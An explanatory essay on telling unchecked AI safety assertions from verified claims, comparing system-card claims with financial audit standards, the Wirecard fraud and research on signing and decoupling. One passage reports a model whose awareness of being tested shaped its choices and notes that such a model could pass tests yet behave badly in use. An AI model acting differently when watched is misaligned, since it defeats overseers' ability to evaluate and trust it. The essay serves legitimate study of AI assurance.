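# Assertions and verifications in AI safety compliance evidence

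## What it means to state a safety claim and to verify one

Companies that develop advanced AI models publish documents about the models' dangers, and many of these documents contain claims such as "We tested the model for dangerous biological capability and found it below our threshold." Companies use such claims to justify releasing a model, and regulators and customers use them to decide how far to trust it. Sometimes a person outside the company has checked the claim, with enough access and independence to discover if it was false. Often nobody outside has checked, and readers have only the company's word for it, but the claim can be worded identically in both cases.

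Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, contains a real claim of this kind. Fable and Mythos are one model with stricter and looser safeguards, and Anthropic judged that it "falls short of the CB-2 threshold". By Anthropic's definition, a model crosses that threshold if it could stand in for the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new chemical or biological weapon. To tell whether anyone outside Anthropic checked the judgment, a reader would need to know:

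- Who wrote the tests, who ran them and who graded the answers?
- Which version of the model did they test, and with which safeguards switched on?
- Who set the threshold, and what result would have counted as crossing it?
- Did any outsider see the raw results, or only the summary that the public sees?
- Did that outsider reach a separate conclusion about the threshold, with the freedom to publish it?

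Researchers have turned some of these questions into a checklist. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, list what a developer should report about a chemical or biological test, including the exact model version, the safeguards active during testing, the results that would rule the dangerous capability in or out, and any notable disagreement over what the results mean. Developers seldom publish that much. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, list typical safety claims and the material a reader would need to evaluate them. One example is the claim that outside testers found that a model's added help with weapons did not exceed a threshold. They report that companies almost never publish the test protocol or the reasoning behind the threshold for such claims.

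Anthropic reports in its card that it ran most of its evaluations in-house. Outsiders contributed to the biological ones: the firms SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science helped develop virology tasks, Dyno Therapeutics partnered on two tests of biological sequence design, and outside experts joined the panels that tested whether the model could help with weapons. The biology experts gave the model a median score of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 means insight comparable to a world-leading expert. All these people helped produce the evidence, but Anthropic's own staff drew the conclusion about CB-2 from it, and Anthropic names no outsider in the card who examined that conclusion. Anthropic does cite testing by the evaluation group METR, with findings consistent with its own, for a different claim, that the model poses a low risk of automating AI research, but METR's work is not evidence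 for the biological claim.

### Claims, evidence and checks

A claim is a statement that can be true or false. Vishwarupe and colleagues separate claims that describe a measurement, such as the share of harmful prompts that a model refuses on a named test, from claims that pass a judgment, such as that the model is safe enough to release. As a working rule, they count a claim as a judgment if its authors use it to argue for a release decision, a threshold crossing or the adequacy of a safeguard. "Below our threshold" is a judgment by that rule, so checking it means confirming the scores and then asking whether they support the conclusion. The second step is harder for CB-2 because Anthropic rests its conclusion on the model's weak original ideas, poor strategic judgment and tendency to make errors that only an expert would catch, and no single score can establish any of these.

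Evidence is anything that should change a reader's confidence in a claim. This includes records such as test results and computer logs, as well as the company's own statements, though these may count for little. Even a thorough review uses both kinds. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists what a developer might show an auditor, including model weights, training records and board minutes, as well as signed statements by the company's managers, which financial auditors call management representations.

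An assertion is a statement that a company makes about its own system or conduct and that no one else has checked. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the November launch post for the successor models, Anthropic wrote that Fable has "strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards" and gave this as the reason it could offer the model to all users. The sentence doesn't mention a test or who ran one, so a reader has to look elsewhere to learn what "strong" is based on.

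Brundage and colleagues define verification as confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true, such as a figure for the computing power that a company used in training. They distinguish this from evaluation, which is any activity that measures, characterizes or analyzes a model, a system or the organization that runs it. They use "assessment" for work that includes either or both. They define an audit as a systematic assessment by a qualified party that provides assurance about stated information or about compliance with a standard.

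Evaluating a model and verifying a claim about it can each happen without the other. A developer that runs a virology test on its model has evaluated the model, but an outside reader still has only the developer's word for the score, the test conditions and the absence of other, worse scores. An outsider who reruns the test or goes through the original transcripts is verifying the developer's claim. Verification can also involve no contact with the model, as when a reviewer compares the date of a test in the company's logs with the release date. An outside laboratory that designs its own test and publishes the result has evaluated the model independently, but has not necessarily verified anything the company wrote.

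In AI safety compliance, an activity counts as verification only if it could have shown the claim to be false. A reviewer who reads a company's summary and agrees that it sounds reasonable has not verified the claim.

Assurance is the confidence a reader may reasonably draw from a reviewer's conclusion. It varies with the scope of the review, the reviewer's access and the methods used, which is why Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels.

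### Why "attestation" misleads

These definitions don't specify who does the checking. Other industries have settled terms for this in ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary for testing, inspection and certification from two international standards bodies. An activity is first-party if the organization that provides the product carries it out. It is second-party if someone with a user's interest in the product, such as a purchaser or a regulator that protects consumers, carries it out. It is third-party if the person or organization that carries it out is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the product.

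In a note to the first of these definitions, ISO/IEC counts work as first-party even when an external body does it, if that body acts on behalf of the provider and under its control. Its example is a consultant who performs a company's internal audits. Test results therefore do not become third-party evidence merely because an outside firm ran the tests to an AI developer's instructions.

ISO/IEC also distinguishes verification, which confirms that a claim about past events or existing results is truthful, from validation, which confirms that a claim about a future use is plausible. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on a test of virology knowledge, and an outsider with the right access could verify that score. The claim that a set of safeguards will keep the risk of catastrophe low is about the future, so a reviewer could at most validate it in these terms.

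"Attestation" covers both a provider's statements about its own product and an independent body's statements about it. ISO/IEC defines attestation as issuing a statement, based on a decision, that someone has demonstrated that the requirements are met. The standard calls the provider's statement a declaration and the independent body's a certification. The 2004 edition introduced "attestation" to replace "assurance of conformity", as ISO/IEC explained there, so the new term covers a company's statement about itself without promising assurance.

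Usage in AI adds to the confusion about the word "attestation". McCaslin and colleagues recommend that a developer who has to withhold sensitive test details show them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and include that body's statement in the report. They call this statement an attestation, meaning an outsider's account. In computer security, the word can mean a signed record that a chip produces about its own configuration. A reader who sees only "attested" in a safety document therefore knows that a statement exists but not who vouches for it.

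### The documents and the parties

Most of the claims appear in four kinds of document. One is the safety framework, a developer's published policy on which risks it will test for and what it will do when a model reaches set thresholds. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, counted at least 12 companies with one, more than twice as many as a year earlier. The claims in a framework are mostly promises, so an outsider can verify them only later, by looking at what the company did. The promises can also be loose. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one framework in which the developer promises to have outsiders stress-test its safeguards if it decides that a deployment warrants this and good testing is available. Under the same framework, the company's internal advisory group "may opt to get" independent expert opinion. The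 raters gave that developer 25% for third-party verification of its deployment safeguards.

A system card, which some developers call a model card or model report, accompanies the release of a model and reports the tests and safeguards. A risk report is a developer's argument that the risk from its models is at a stated level. Anthropic publishes one at intervals, covering all its current models. The August 2026 report describes the situation as of July 15, so the system card for Mythos 5.1 had to explain how the new model changed that assessment. A safety case is a structured argument that ties a claim about safety to the evidence for it. A system card can contain excellent measurements without such an argument, and the reader then has to guess how the measurements led to the decision.

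The parties to these documents see very different evidence. The developer can see everything it has recorded, including failed tests, abandoned versions of the model and internal disagreements. An outside evaluator sees what its agreement with the developer allows, which in most current work is the model's answers through an ordinary interface, without access to its internals. A regulator sees the public documents and whatever the law entitles it to demand. A customer sees the public documents and how the product behaves when the customer uses it.

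Some information about evaluations reaches selected outsiders but not the public. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, note that several developers already share many details of their evaluations with particular outside organizations, such as national AI safety institutes. A system card with few details is therefore weak evidence that no outsider has examined the evaluations, but it leaves the public unable to tell whether anyone has.

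### What a statement weighs against a test

A short calculation with hypothetical figures shows how much the two kinds of evidence can differ.

Suppose that a reader is 70% confident that a company has some safety property, for instance that its safeguards block a certain kind of request. Among 1,000 companies in that position, 700 would have the property and 300 would lack it. Suppose that 99% of those that have it say so, and that 90% of those that lack it also say so, whether from error, optimism or deceit. That makes 693 true statements and 270 false ones. The chance that a company making the statement has the property is

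693 / (693 + 270) ≈ 0.72

The reader has moved from 70% to about 72%. Now replace the statement with a test that a company passes 95% of the time when it has the property and 20% of the time when it lacks it. Of the 1,000 companies, 665 pass deservedly and 60 pass by mistake, and the chance becomes

665 / (665 + 60) ≈ 0.92

This is Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. The strength of the evidence is how often it appears when the claim is true, divided by how often it appears when the claim is false. This ratio is 0.99 / 0.90, or 1.1, for the statement and 0.95 / 0.20, or 4.75, for the test. Companies with the property make the statement and pass the test at similar rates (99% and 95%). Nearly all the difference comes from companies without the property, 90% of which can make the statement but only 20% of which can pass the test.

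When nearly every company says it has a property, the absence of that statement is far more informative than its presence. In the same example, only 7 of the 700 companies with the property don't state it, compared with 30 of the 300 without it, so silence would lower the reader's confidence from 70% to about 19%.

It is unclear how often AI companies would make false statements. McCaslin and colleagues cite companies in other industries that gave false or misleading assurances about their products, including Volkswagen, which manipulated emissions tests of its diesel cars, and Merck, which obscured worrying data about the drug Vioxx for five years. These cases show that companies sometimes make such statements, but they are a poor guide to how often, because nobody compiles a matching list of companies that told the truth.

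Even with this arithmetic, an assertion may be true and useful when nobody has checked it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra states that the model reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability under the company's own framework. This means that, with the right tools, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. A company whose model fell short of that level would have less reason to announce that it had reached it, because the announcement invites scrutiny and calls for more expensive protections. The ratio for such an admission is probably well above 1.1. The statement also advertises a powerful product, but outsiders can act on it at once, and it is specific enough for them to test.

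The other qualification is that a verification may be weak, or may test the wrong thing. Models increasingly recognize when they are being tested. The forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's own finding that in 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit of Mythos 5.2's behavior, the model's internal activity linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice it made. By cheema's reading, Anthropic gave little indication of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. A model that behaves well only when it notices a test can pass and still behave badly in use. If companies without the property passed 90% of the time instead of 20% in the calculation above, a pass would raise confidence only from 70% to about 71%, slightly less than the bare statement did.

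Even strong verification is of little use if the claim is trivial or the test measures the wrong thing. Brundage and colleagues write that if a company claims only that it "thought about safety before deploying this system", there is little value in verifying it, so they want auditors to measure companies against outside standards as well as their own claims. A test that seems relevant can also measure the wrong thing. One of Anthropic's biological evaluations tests whether a model can design DNA fragments that evade the screening systems of companies that make DNA to order. Anthropic is increasingly concerned that the results are poor evidence of whether the designs would work biologically, because the automatic grading may reject valid approaches and accept others that would not yield a functioning virus. It plans to retire the test. An outsider could rerun it and reproduce Anthropic's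 score exactly without learning whether the model can help anyone make a pathogen.

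## How financial auditors treat management's statements

Financial auditors depend on assertions that they can't fully check, such as managers' statements about which contracts they have signed, what they intend to do with a factory and whether they have handed over all the records. The profession has therefore written rules on how much weight an auditor may give to such statements. In most countries these rules are the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs), or national versions of them. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes the ISAs, one of which, ISA 580, deals entirely with written statements by management.

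### What managers must confirm

Australia's edition of ISA 580, AUASB's *ASA 580 Written Representations* (2018), conforms to the international text. The AUASB is the country's standards board for auditors. Near the end of an audit, the auditor asks for a letter from the managers who are responsible for the accounts and know the matters concerned, usually the chief executive and the chief financial officer. They must confirm that:

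- they have fulfilled their responsibility for preparing the financial statements under the applicable accounting rules;
- they have given the auditor all the relevant information and access that they agreed to at the start;
- the company has recorded all its transactions, and the financial statements reflect them.

The auditor can also ask for statements about plans that affect an asset's value, or about every weakness that managers know of in the company's internal controls. Managers may add that they speak to the best of their knowledge and belief. The auditor can accept that wording if the signatories are in a position to know, and may ask them to confirm that they first questioned the right people, such as the engineers who understand an environmental liability. ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, advises that a letter has no value as evidence if the people who sign it know little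 about its subject.

Management's representation letter must be dated as close as practicable to the auditor's report, but not after it, because events up to the report date may require changes to the accounts. The letter must also cover every period in the report, even if the current managers arrived partway through.

### Why the letter is necessary and never sufficient

The IAASB began rewriting ISA 580 in 2004, partly out of concern that auditors relied too heavily on management's representation letters, according to its staff's *Basis for Conclusions* (2008). Under the old standard, auditors obtained a letter on an important matter when they could not reasonably expect other sufficient evidence to exist. A few commenters on the draft wanted to keep this rule. The board refused because it thought such cases were extremely rare and feared that the rule would encourage over-reliance. An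 auditor who faces such a case must now consider changing the audit opinion, so readers can learn about a gap in the evidence that a letter might once have covered.

The board still made the letter compulsory, mainly because auditors can't establish completeness by searching a company's files. They may find a hidden contract but can't rule out others, and they must ask managers whether they have handed over everything before concluding that they have. The letter may also be indispensable where the accounts depend on what managers intend. If an investment's value depends on whether the company plans to keep or sell it, only the managers can state the plan. Even then, the auditor considers whether they carried out their past intentions and whether the company is able to carry out this one.

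Under ISA 580, management's representation letters "do not provide sufficient appropriate audit evidence on their own" about anything they cover. Even a letter that the auditor has good reason to trust doesn't change how much other evidence the auditor must gather, or what kind. A manager with a long record of honesty can still sign accounts that contain errors nobody at the company has noticed, and finding those errors is part of the auditor's job. If a convincing letter reduced the testing, managers would also have some control over how closely the auditor examined them.

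### When managers refuse to sign or the auditor doubts them

An auditor who is satisfied with the accounts gives an unqualified, or "clean", opinion. An auditor who approves them except for a stated matter gives a qualified opinion, and one who can't reach an opinion issues a disclaimer. Lenders and investors take a disclaimer very seriously because it means nobody outside the company has vouched for the accounts.

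If managers withhold any statement that the auditor has requested, the auditor must discuss the matter with them, reassess their integrity and consider how the refusal affects the reliability of their other statements. The auditor must disclaim an opinion if managers withhold one of the core confirmations listed above, or if doubts about their integrity are serious enough to make those confirmations unreliable. Lesser doubts about managers' competence, honesty or diligence also affect evidence outside the letter, because the same managers oversee the records that the auditor uses for other tests. If the letter contradicts other evidence, the auditor must try to resolve the conflict and, if that fails, reconsider the managers' reliability.

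Most commenters on the draft opposed the automatic disclaimer. They wanted auditors to judge how serious each refusal was, and some expected disclaimers to become more common. The IAASB kept the rule but narrowed it by removing a detailed list of matters that managers had to confirm. Under the draft, omitting a single item from that list would have forced a disclaimer. The board also considered letting auditors rebut the presumption that a refusal requires a disclaimer, but it could not identify circumstances that would justify doing so.

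The board argued that possible omissions cast doubt on the accounts as a whole because they can't be confined to one figure. It also regarded a refusal to sign as strong evidence of unresolved problems, even if everything had looked correct until then. Since nearly all managers sign, the auditor learns far more from a refusal than from a signature, as with the safety statements in the earlier calculation.

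### The American rule

Auditors of companies listed in the US follow a separate set of rules, *Auditing Standards of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board*. Congress created this regulator, the PCAOB, in 2002. Its standard on management's letters is AS 2805.

| | ISA 580 | AS 2805 |
|---|---|---|
| What the letter covers | The core confirmations, plus whatever other standards or the auditor require | About twenty specific matters, plus others that suit the business |
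| Date | As near as practicable to the auditor's report, never after it | The date of the auditor's report |
| If managers refuse | The auditor must disclaim if a core confirmation is missing | No clean opinion; ordinarily a disclaimer or resignation, but a qualified opinion is possible |

The American letter is more detailed. In the PCAOB's sample letter, managers state that they know of no fraud involving management and no allegations of fraud from employees, analysts or short sellers. They also state that they have no undisclosed side agreements. They may limit many of their statements to matters large enough to influence a reader of the accounts, but not statements about fraud by managers or by employees with significant roles in internal control.

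The American rule on refusals leaves more to the auditor's judgment, but the PCAOB's AS 2805 is explicit that a written statement from managers doesn't replace a necessary test. If something prevents the auditor from performing such a test on an important matter, the PCAOB treats this as a limit on the audit's scope, and the auditor should qualify or disclaim the opinion, even if managers have made a written statement about it.

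### Ranking the evidence

AS 1105, the PCAOB's standard on audit evidence, gives general rules for ranking reliability. Evidence from a knowledgeable source independent of the company is more reliable than evidence only from inside it. Evidence the auditor obtains directly is better than evidence obtained indirectly, and original documents are better than copies or scans. The company's own records are more reliable if its controls over them work. ISA 500, the international standard on audit evidence, ranks evidence similarly and also places documents above oral statements.

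A management letter is good evidence by most of these tests, because it is a written original that the auditor receives directly. But it comes from the people whose work the auditor is examining, and improving its form can't change that. The PCAOB also warns that more evidence of one type can't make up for that type's poor quality, and that questioning the company's staff is never enough by itself to support an important claim.

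Confirmation, which ISA 505 covers, is the most familiar way to get evidence from outside the company. To check a bank balance, the auditor decides what to ask and whom to ask, writes the request so that the reply comes straight back to the auditor, and sends it. This control prevents the company from altering the question or the answer. If managers refuse to allow the request, the auditor must find out why, look for other evidence and consider whether the refusal suggests fraud. A reply can still be wrong if the person at the bank is careless or is helping the company deceive its auditor.

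These international standards are old, and some of them are due to be replaced. The IAASB approved the present ISA 580 in December 2007, when it was rewriting its standards. ISA 500 dates from the same rewrite, and the board amended it in 2018. A draft replacement for ISA 500 is open for comment until December 15, 2026, according to the IAASB's *Latest On Our Projects* (2026). The board aims to finish it in late 2027. It would apply about 18 months after approval, according to AUASB's *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), which would mean roughly 2029. Under the draft, information becomes audit evidence only after the auditor has applied audit procedures to it, and the auditor may need to evaluate qualities such as its authenticity and freedom from bias. ISA 505 remains in force, and the board plans to consult on a new version from February 2027.

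The US has replaced its audit confirmation standard with AS 2310, which covers fiscal years ending on or after June 15, 2025. For cash held by a third party, AS 2310 requires auditors to seek confirmation from that party or to look directly at information it maintains.

### How much testing the auditor owes

An audit is meant to provide reasonable assurance, which the PCAOB describes as high but not absolute. The auditor states an opinion that the accounts are fairly presented. A review, a cheaper service that companies often buy for interim accounts, provides limited assurance. The reviewer mostly questions managers and looks for inconsistent figures, and reports only whether anything they found suggests the accounts need changing. A reader who treats a review as an audit therefore gives management's answers more credit than the testing supports.

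The audit risk model connects reasonable assurance to an amount of work. Textbooks usually write it as a product:

AR = IR × CR × DR

- Audit risk (AR) is the risk that the auditor gives an inappropriate opinion on accounts that contain a material misstatement, meaning an error or falsehood large enough to matter to readers.
- Inherent risk (IR) is how prone a claim in the accounts is to such a misstatement before anyone considers the company's controls.
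- Control risk (CR) is the risk that the company's own controls fail to prevent the misstatement or catch it in time.
- Detection risk (DR) is the risk that the auditor's procedures miss it.

The auditor can assess the company's inherent and control risk but can't set them. What the auditor can change is detection risk, by testing more or testing better. Suppose that the auditor will tolerate an audit risk of 5%, and assesses inherent risk at 0.8 and control risk at 0.5. Then

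DR = 0.05 / (0.8 × 0.5) = 0.125

Out of 100 accounts like this one, 80 would contain a material misstatement if there were no controls. The controls would catch half of these, leaving 40. The auditor may miss at most 5 of the 40, so the tests must find at least seven out of eight.

For example, suppose the misstatement affects 5% of the company's invoices and the auditor would recognize it in any affected invoice. The probability that a random sample of n invoices contains no affected ones is about 0.95ⁿ, which falls below 0.125 at 41 invoices.

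A management letter does almost nothing to reduce that work. Even if 5% of managers whose accounts contain a material misstatement refused to sign, an auditor who relied on the letter alone would have a detection risk of 0.95 and an audit risk of 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.95, or 38%. If the auditor used the letter alongside the sample, and the two failed independently, the sample could shrink from 41 invoices to 40. They probably wouldn't fail independently, since managers who create false invoices will also sign the letter. The ISA 580 rule that a reliable letter doesn't reduce other testing therefore adds very little work.

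Under the PCAOB's standards, an auditor who plans to rely on a company's controls, and so to set control risk below the maximum, must have evidence from testing them. Without that evidence, control risk in the example is 1, detection risk can be no higher than 0.0625, and the sample grows to 55 invoices.

These figures are more precise than the judgments behind them. Nobody can measure an inherent risk of 0.8, and the PCAOB describes audit risk only as "a function of" its components, without giving a formula. The share of clean opinions that are wrong can also exceed the 5% target. In the example, 60 accounts are correct and the auditor misses 5 that are not, so even with no false alarms, 5 of the 65 clean opinions, or nearly 8%, are wrong. The most serious problem is that multiplying the risks assumes the company's controls and the auditor's tests fail independently, but senior managers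 who commit fraud can override the controls and forge the documents that the auditor asks to see.

### Wirecard

This happened at Wirecard, a German payments company audited by EY, one of the four largest accounting firms. By 2020 Wirecard reported €1.9 billion in trust accounts in Asia, nearly a quarter of its assets (Accountancy Age, *EY's Wirecard audit exposes potential fraud*, 2020).

The Financial Times reported in June 2020 that EY had failed for several years to ask a Singapore bank directly whether it held large sums for Wirecard. According to its sources, EY relied on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and from the trustee who supposedly managed the money. According to Silicon Canals, a technology news site, KPMG could not obtain original confirmations from the banks for a special audit that it reported on in April 2020, and Wirecard's managers supplied copies, scans and PDFs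 that had passed through intermediaries. Wirecard's former head of accounting later admitted to forging documents that KPMG had requested about a separate €50 million payment, according to people who spoke to The Irish Times (2022). He denied taking part in the wider fraud.

The scheme collapsed within days of EY receiving the banks' answers. By then the money was supposedly at two banks in the Philippines, and both told EY they could not match the account numbers to any account (Philstar, *Crisis deepens at Wirecard as auditor says $2.1 billion missing*, 2020). The head of one, BDO Unibank, told reporters that "Wirecard is not even a depositor" (Fortune, 2020). Wirecard disclosed the problem on June 18, conceded four days later that the money probably didn't exist, and filed for insolvency on June 25.

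EY said it had faced an elaborate fraud involving several parties, and that even robust procedures may not uncover collusion. This defence has some merit, because BDO's head blamed a "rogue employee" for forging its officers' signatures, and an insider at a bank could falsify a direct confirmation too. But the documents the Financial Times described would have ranked low on the auditors' own scale, since they were copies that came indirectly from parties who wanted the auditor to believe them. Germany's audit regulator concluded in 2023 that EY had breached its professional duties and fined it €500,000.

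Some facts about individual responsibility remain open. A Munich court annulled Wirecard's accounts for 2017 and 2018 without deciding whether particular bank confirmations were forgeries, according to BTW Media. Rhein-Zeitung's *Wirecard-Prozess* (2026) reports that the former chief executive, Markus Braun, is on trial and presents himself as a victim, which the judges called baseless in September. Heute's *Vor Wirecard-Urteil* (2026) reports that the court trying him plans to give its verdict on January 14.

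### Whether signing makes a statement truer

The IAASB says it requires a letter partly because a written request may make managers think harder about what they are confirming. If signing made people more careful or more honest, a signed safety statement would deserve more weight than an unsigned one.

The largest real-world trial of this idea began in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of every company listed in the US to certify its annual and quarterly reports. An executive who willfully certifies a false report faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $5 million. Shortly before the law passed, the Securities and Exchange Commission ordered the heads of 947 large companies to swear to their recent accounts.

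Economists used that order to test whether investors responded to certification. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007), in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, found no significant reaction in share prices. Hirtle (2006) looked only at the 42 bank holding companies under the order and found that their shares rose when executives certified, with larger gains at banks whose finances were harder for outsiders to judge. Certification may therefore have given investors information about companies they otherwise knew little about. Both studies measured what investors believed, not whether the accounts were accurate.

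Lobo and Zhou (2006) found that companies reported more cautiously after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act passed, recognizing losses sooner and making fewer accounting adjustments that raised profits. Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008) also found less manipulation through accounting adjustments, but more through real business decisions, such as cutting research spending to reach a profit target. The figures that executives signed may therefore have become more accurate without executives becoming less willing to mislead. Neither study can isolate the effect of having executives sign, because the same law created the PCAOB, tightened auditors' independence and required reports on internal controls. The signing requirement did not prevent all false reporting. In 2003, the former finance chief of HealthSouth, a hospital company, pleaded guilty to falsely certifying its accounts.

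Experiments can isolate the effect of a signature, but the best-known attempt has been discredited. Shu, Mazar and colleagues (2012) reported that people were more honest if they signed a form at the top, before filling it in, than if they signed at the bottom. In one study, participants solved puzzles for money and reported their own scores. According to the paper, 37% of those who signed first overstated their results, compared with 79% of those who signed last. The paper also found that customers of a car insurance company reported about 10% more mileage, which tends to raise premiums, when they signed at the top.

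All five researchers and two others then tested the finding again (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020). They ran five variations with 4,559 participants in total, repeated the puzzle experiment directly with 1,235, and found no effect of signing first. They also noticed that the two groups of insurance customers had differed widely in mileage before the experiment began, which shouldn't happen if the company had assigned the forms at random. In August 2021 the blog Data Colada showed that the reported mileages were spread almost evenly from zero to 50,000 miles, with none higher, a pattern that real drivers would not produce. The bloggers concluded that someone had fabricated the data but did not establish who. The journal retracted the 2012 paper a month later.

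The failed result concerned where people sign, so it does not settle whether signing itself makes them more honest. There is little good evidence that it does. The stronger reasons for requiring a signature are legal and practical. A signature fixes the wording and date of a statement, identifies a person whom a court can hold responsible, and makes a refusal to sign visible. For an AI safety statement, a signature makes someone accountable only if signing a false statement has consequences for that person.

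### How far the method carries over to AI

Auditors judge accounts against rules that the company didn't write, including rules on what counts as revenue. Under ISAE 3000, the international standard for assurance on subjects other than past financial information, a reviewer also needs suitable criteria, which must be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. AI developers mostly write their own criteria. An outsider could check whether Anthropic applied its definition of the CB-2 threshold faithfully to Mythos 5.1, but would have no accepted rule for judging whether the threshold is in the right place. Agreed rules on what to disclose about a test could come sooner than agreed thresholds, because experts can agree that a developer should name the model version without agreeing on how much risk is tolerable.

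Financial records also have a structure that makes some lies hard to sustain. In double-entry bookkeeping, every transaction appears in at least two accounts. A company that invents a sale must also invent the cash it received or the customer who owes it, and an auditor can check for either. Wirecard's invented business required invented cash, and the fraud was exposed when the banks denied holding it. A developer that runs a dangerous-capability test five times and publishes only the most reassuring result doesn't have to invent a matching record. Computing logs and bills may show that more runs took place, but they don't have to reconcile with the system card. Completeness is therefore even harder to test for a reviewer of AI safety than for a financial auditor, who already finds it the hardest claim to test.

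Outside parties can confirm a few safety claims. A cloud provider could state how much computing power it supplied for a training run. A reviewer of the Mythos 5.1 system card could ask SecureBio which tests it helped develop and which model versions it saw. By the logic of ISA 505, SecureBio should reply directly to the reviewer, not through Anthropic. But no outside party can confirm whether a model could replace a world-leading weapons expert in the way a bank can confirm an account balance. The nearest substitute is reperformance, the auditors' term for independently repeating a procedure that the company carried out.

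Reperformance could be more powerful for AI than for accounts. A stockroom that was full on December 31 may be empty by February, but a reviewer can retest a model months later if the developer has kept the same version and grants access. The PCAOB warns that people may perform a process differently when an auditor watches them. This problem is worse with AI, because a model that recognizes a test may also behave differently, however many times the reviewer repeats it.

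Auditors can also add up errors. If they find misstatements of €2 million and €3 million, they can compare the total with the amount that would mislead a reader. AI safety reviewers have no equivalent way to decide when small faults add up to a serious one, because there is no common unit for faults such as an omitted virology test and a safeguard that fails on some requests.

Accounts also contain many forecasts, such as how many borrowers will fail to repay. The PCAOB lets an auditor work out a range of reasonable estimates and treat the gap between the company's figure and the nearest reasonable one as a misstatement. Responses to the IAASB's 2026 survey on auditing estimates pointed to continuing trouble with developing such figures and ranges. A bank can at least compare its forecasts with years of past loans, while an AI developer that forecasts the risk of a catastrophe has no comparable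 record.

Much of the auditor's method still applies despite these differences. The PCAOB divides management's claims about accounts into types, including claims that something exists or occurred, that the record is complete and that the value is right. A reviewer could treat "we tested the model and it scored below our threshold" in the same way, asking separately whether the test took place, whether the developer ran others and whether the score is correct. The ranking of evidence also carries over, as does the practice of giving no credit to internal controls that nobody has tested. For example, a reviewer should not lower their estimate of risk merely because a developer has a compliance team.

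The management letter would also be useful, mostly for confirming that the evidence is complete. A developer could confirm in writing that the reviewer has seen every test of a dangerous capability on the released model and its earlier versions, including abandoned runs. Some outside evaluators now use assurance checklists for a similar purpose. Following ISA 580, the developer would sign close to publication, so that the statement covers late changes to the model or its safeguards, and the reviewer would decline to give a conclusion if the developer refused to sign.

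That last rule may be hard to apply to AI developers. Listed companies generally need an audit by law, so a disclaimer hurts them, and even then the company usually pays the auditor who must issue it. A developer with no legal need for a reviewer's conclusion can refuse to sign and still release the model. Auditors also have no specialized standard for this work. The IAASB did not discuss adding AI and cybersecurity assurance to its list of technology matters to monitor until June 2026. For now, a reviewer who uses auditors' methods can give reasonable assurance on narrow factual claims, such as a test score or the date of a run, but has no accepted criteria for giving it on the claim that a model is safe.

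## Why formal compliance separates from practice

Sociologists who study organizations call the separation of formal policy from practice decoupling. A company can write a safety policy, hire people to carry it out and report on it every year while its engineers work much as they did before. This arrangement can be stable and even useful to the organization, and most of those involved may believe they are acting in good faith. An auditor who finds that a company's records don't match its conduct usually suspects error or fraud, but decoupling is another possible explanation.

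### Structures that organizations adopt to look legitimate

The idea that formal compliance separates from practice comes from *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977), which tried to explain why organizations kept adding formal structure that did so little to coordinate work. Researchers who looked inside organizations kept finding that staff broke the rules, decisions went unimplemented and evaluations were too vague to guide anyone. These findings contradicted earlier scholars' assumption that organizations set up departments, rules and programs because these coordinate work efficiently.

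Meyer and Rowan argue that organizations adopt formal structures to gain legitimacy. People share beliefs about what a proper organization has, such as a personnel department or a pollution program. Meyer and Rowan call these beliefs myths because people take them for granted, whatever their effect on the work. An organization that adopts the expected structures gains support and money, and can defend itself against charges of negligence, whether or not the structures improve anything.

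Formal structures cause problems when organizations apply them to daily work. General rules fit particular cases badly, as when a government requires a curriculum that doesn't suit a school's students, and rules from different sources contradict each other. An organization loses support if it rejects the expected structures or openly admits that they don't work. If it promises reform, it concedes that its present arrangements are deficient. Enforcing every rule strictly would only make the conflicts public.

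Organizations therefore tend to keep the formal structure but let the work depart from it. Managers delegate to professionals and don't look closely at what they do. They set vague goals and avoid collecting data on results. Hospitals, in Meyer and Rowan's example, try to ignore information on cure rates. Instead of checking, people assume that everyone is doing their job properly, which the two sociologists call the logic of confidence. Inspection can uncover deviations that undermine this assumption, so organizations inspect as little as possible or turn inspection into a ceremony. On this account, a company has a reason to avoid checks even when nobody is hiding anything.

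Meyer and Rowan did not regard this separation as fraud. They argued that public displays of confidence commit staff to making things work behind the scenes, and may be the most reasonable way to get people's best efforts when the rules don't fit the work.

Meyer and Rowan expected decoupling mostly where outsiders can't easily judge what an organization produces. Customers can inspect a car, and a court can find it defective, but it is much harder to show that a school taught its graduates badly. They counted research units and government agencies, along with schools, among the organizations whose output is hard to judge. An AI developer produces both kinds of work. Its customers soon find out whether a model writes working code, but they can't tell whether its safeguards would stop a skilled person who wanted help with a weapon. If Meyer and Rowan are right, decoupling is more likely in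 the safety work than in the product.

Their paper is theoretical, drawing on illustrations and earlier research, and doesn't measure how common decoupling is. Later researchers looked for it in particular policies. In *Explaining Institutional Decoupling*, Westphal and Zajac (2001) studied large US corporations that came under pressure in the late 1980s and early 1990s to show that they had their managers under control. Many adopted programs to buy back their own shares. Westphal and Zajac followed these programs over six years and found that some companies carried them out while others left them largely symbolic.

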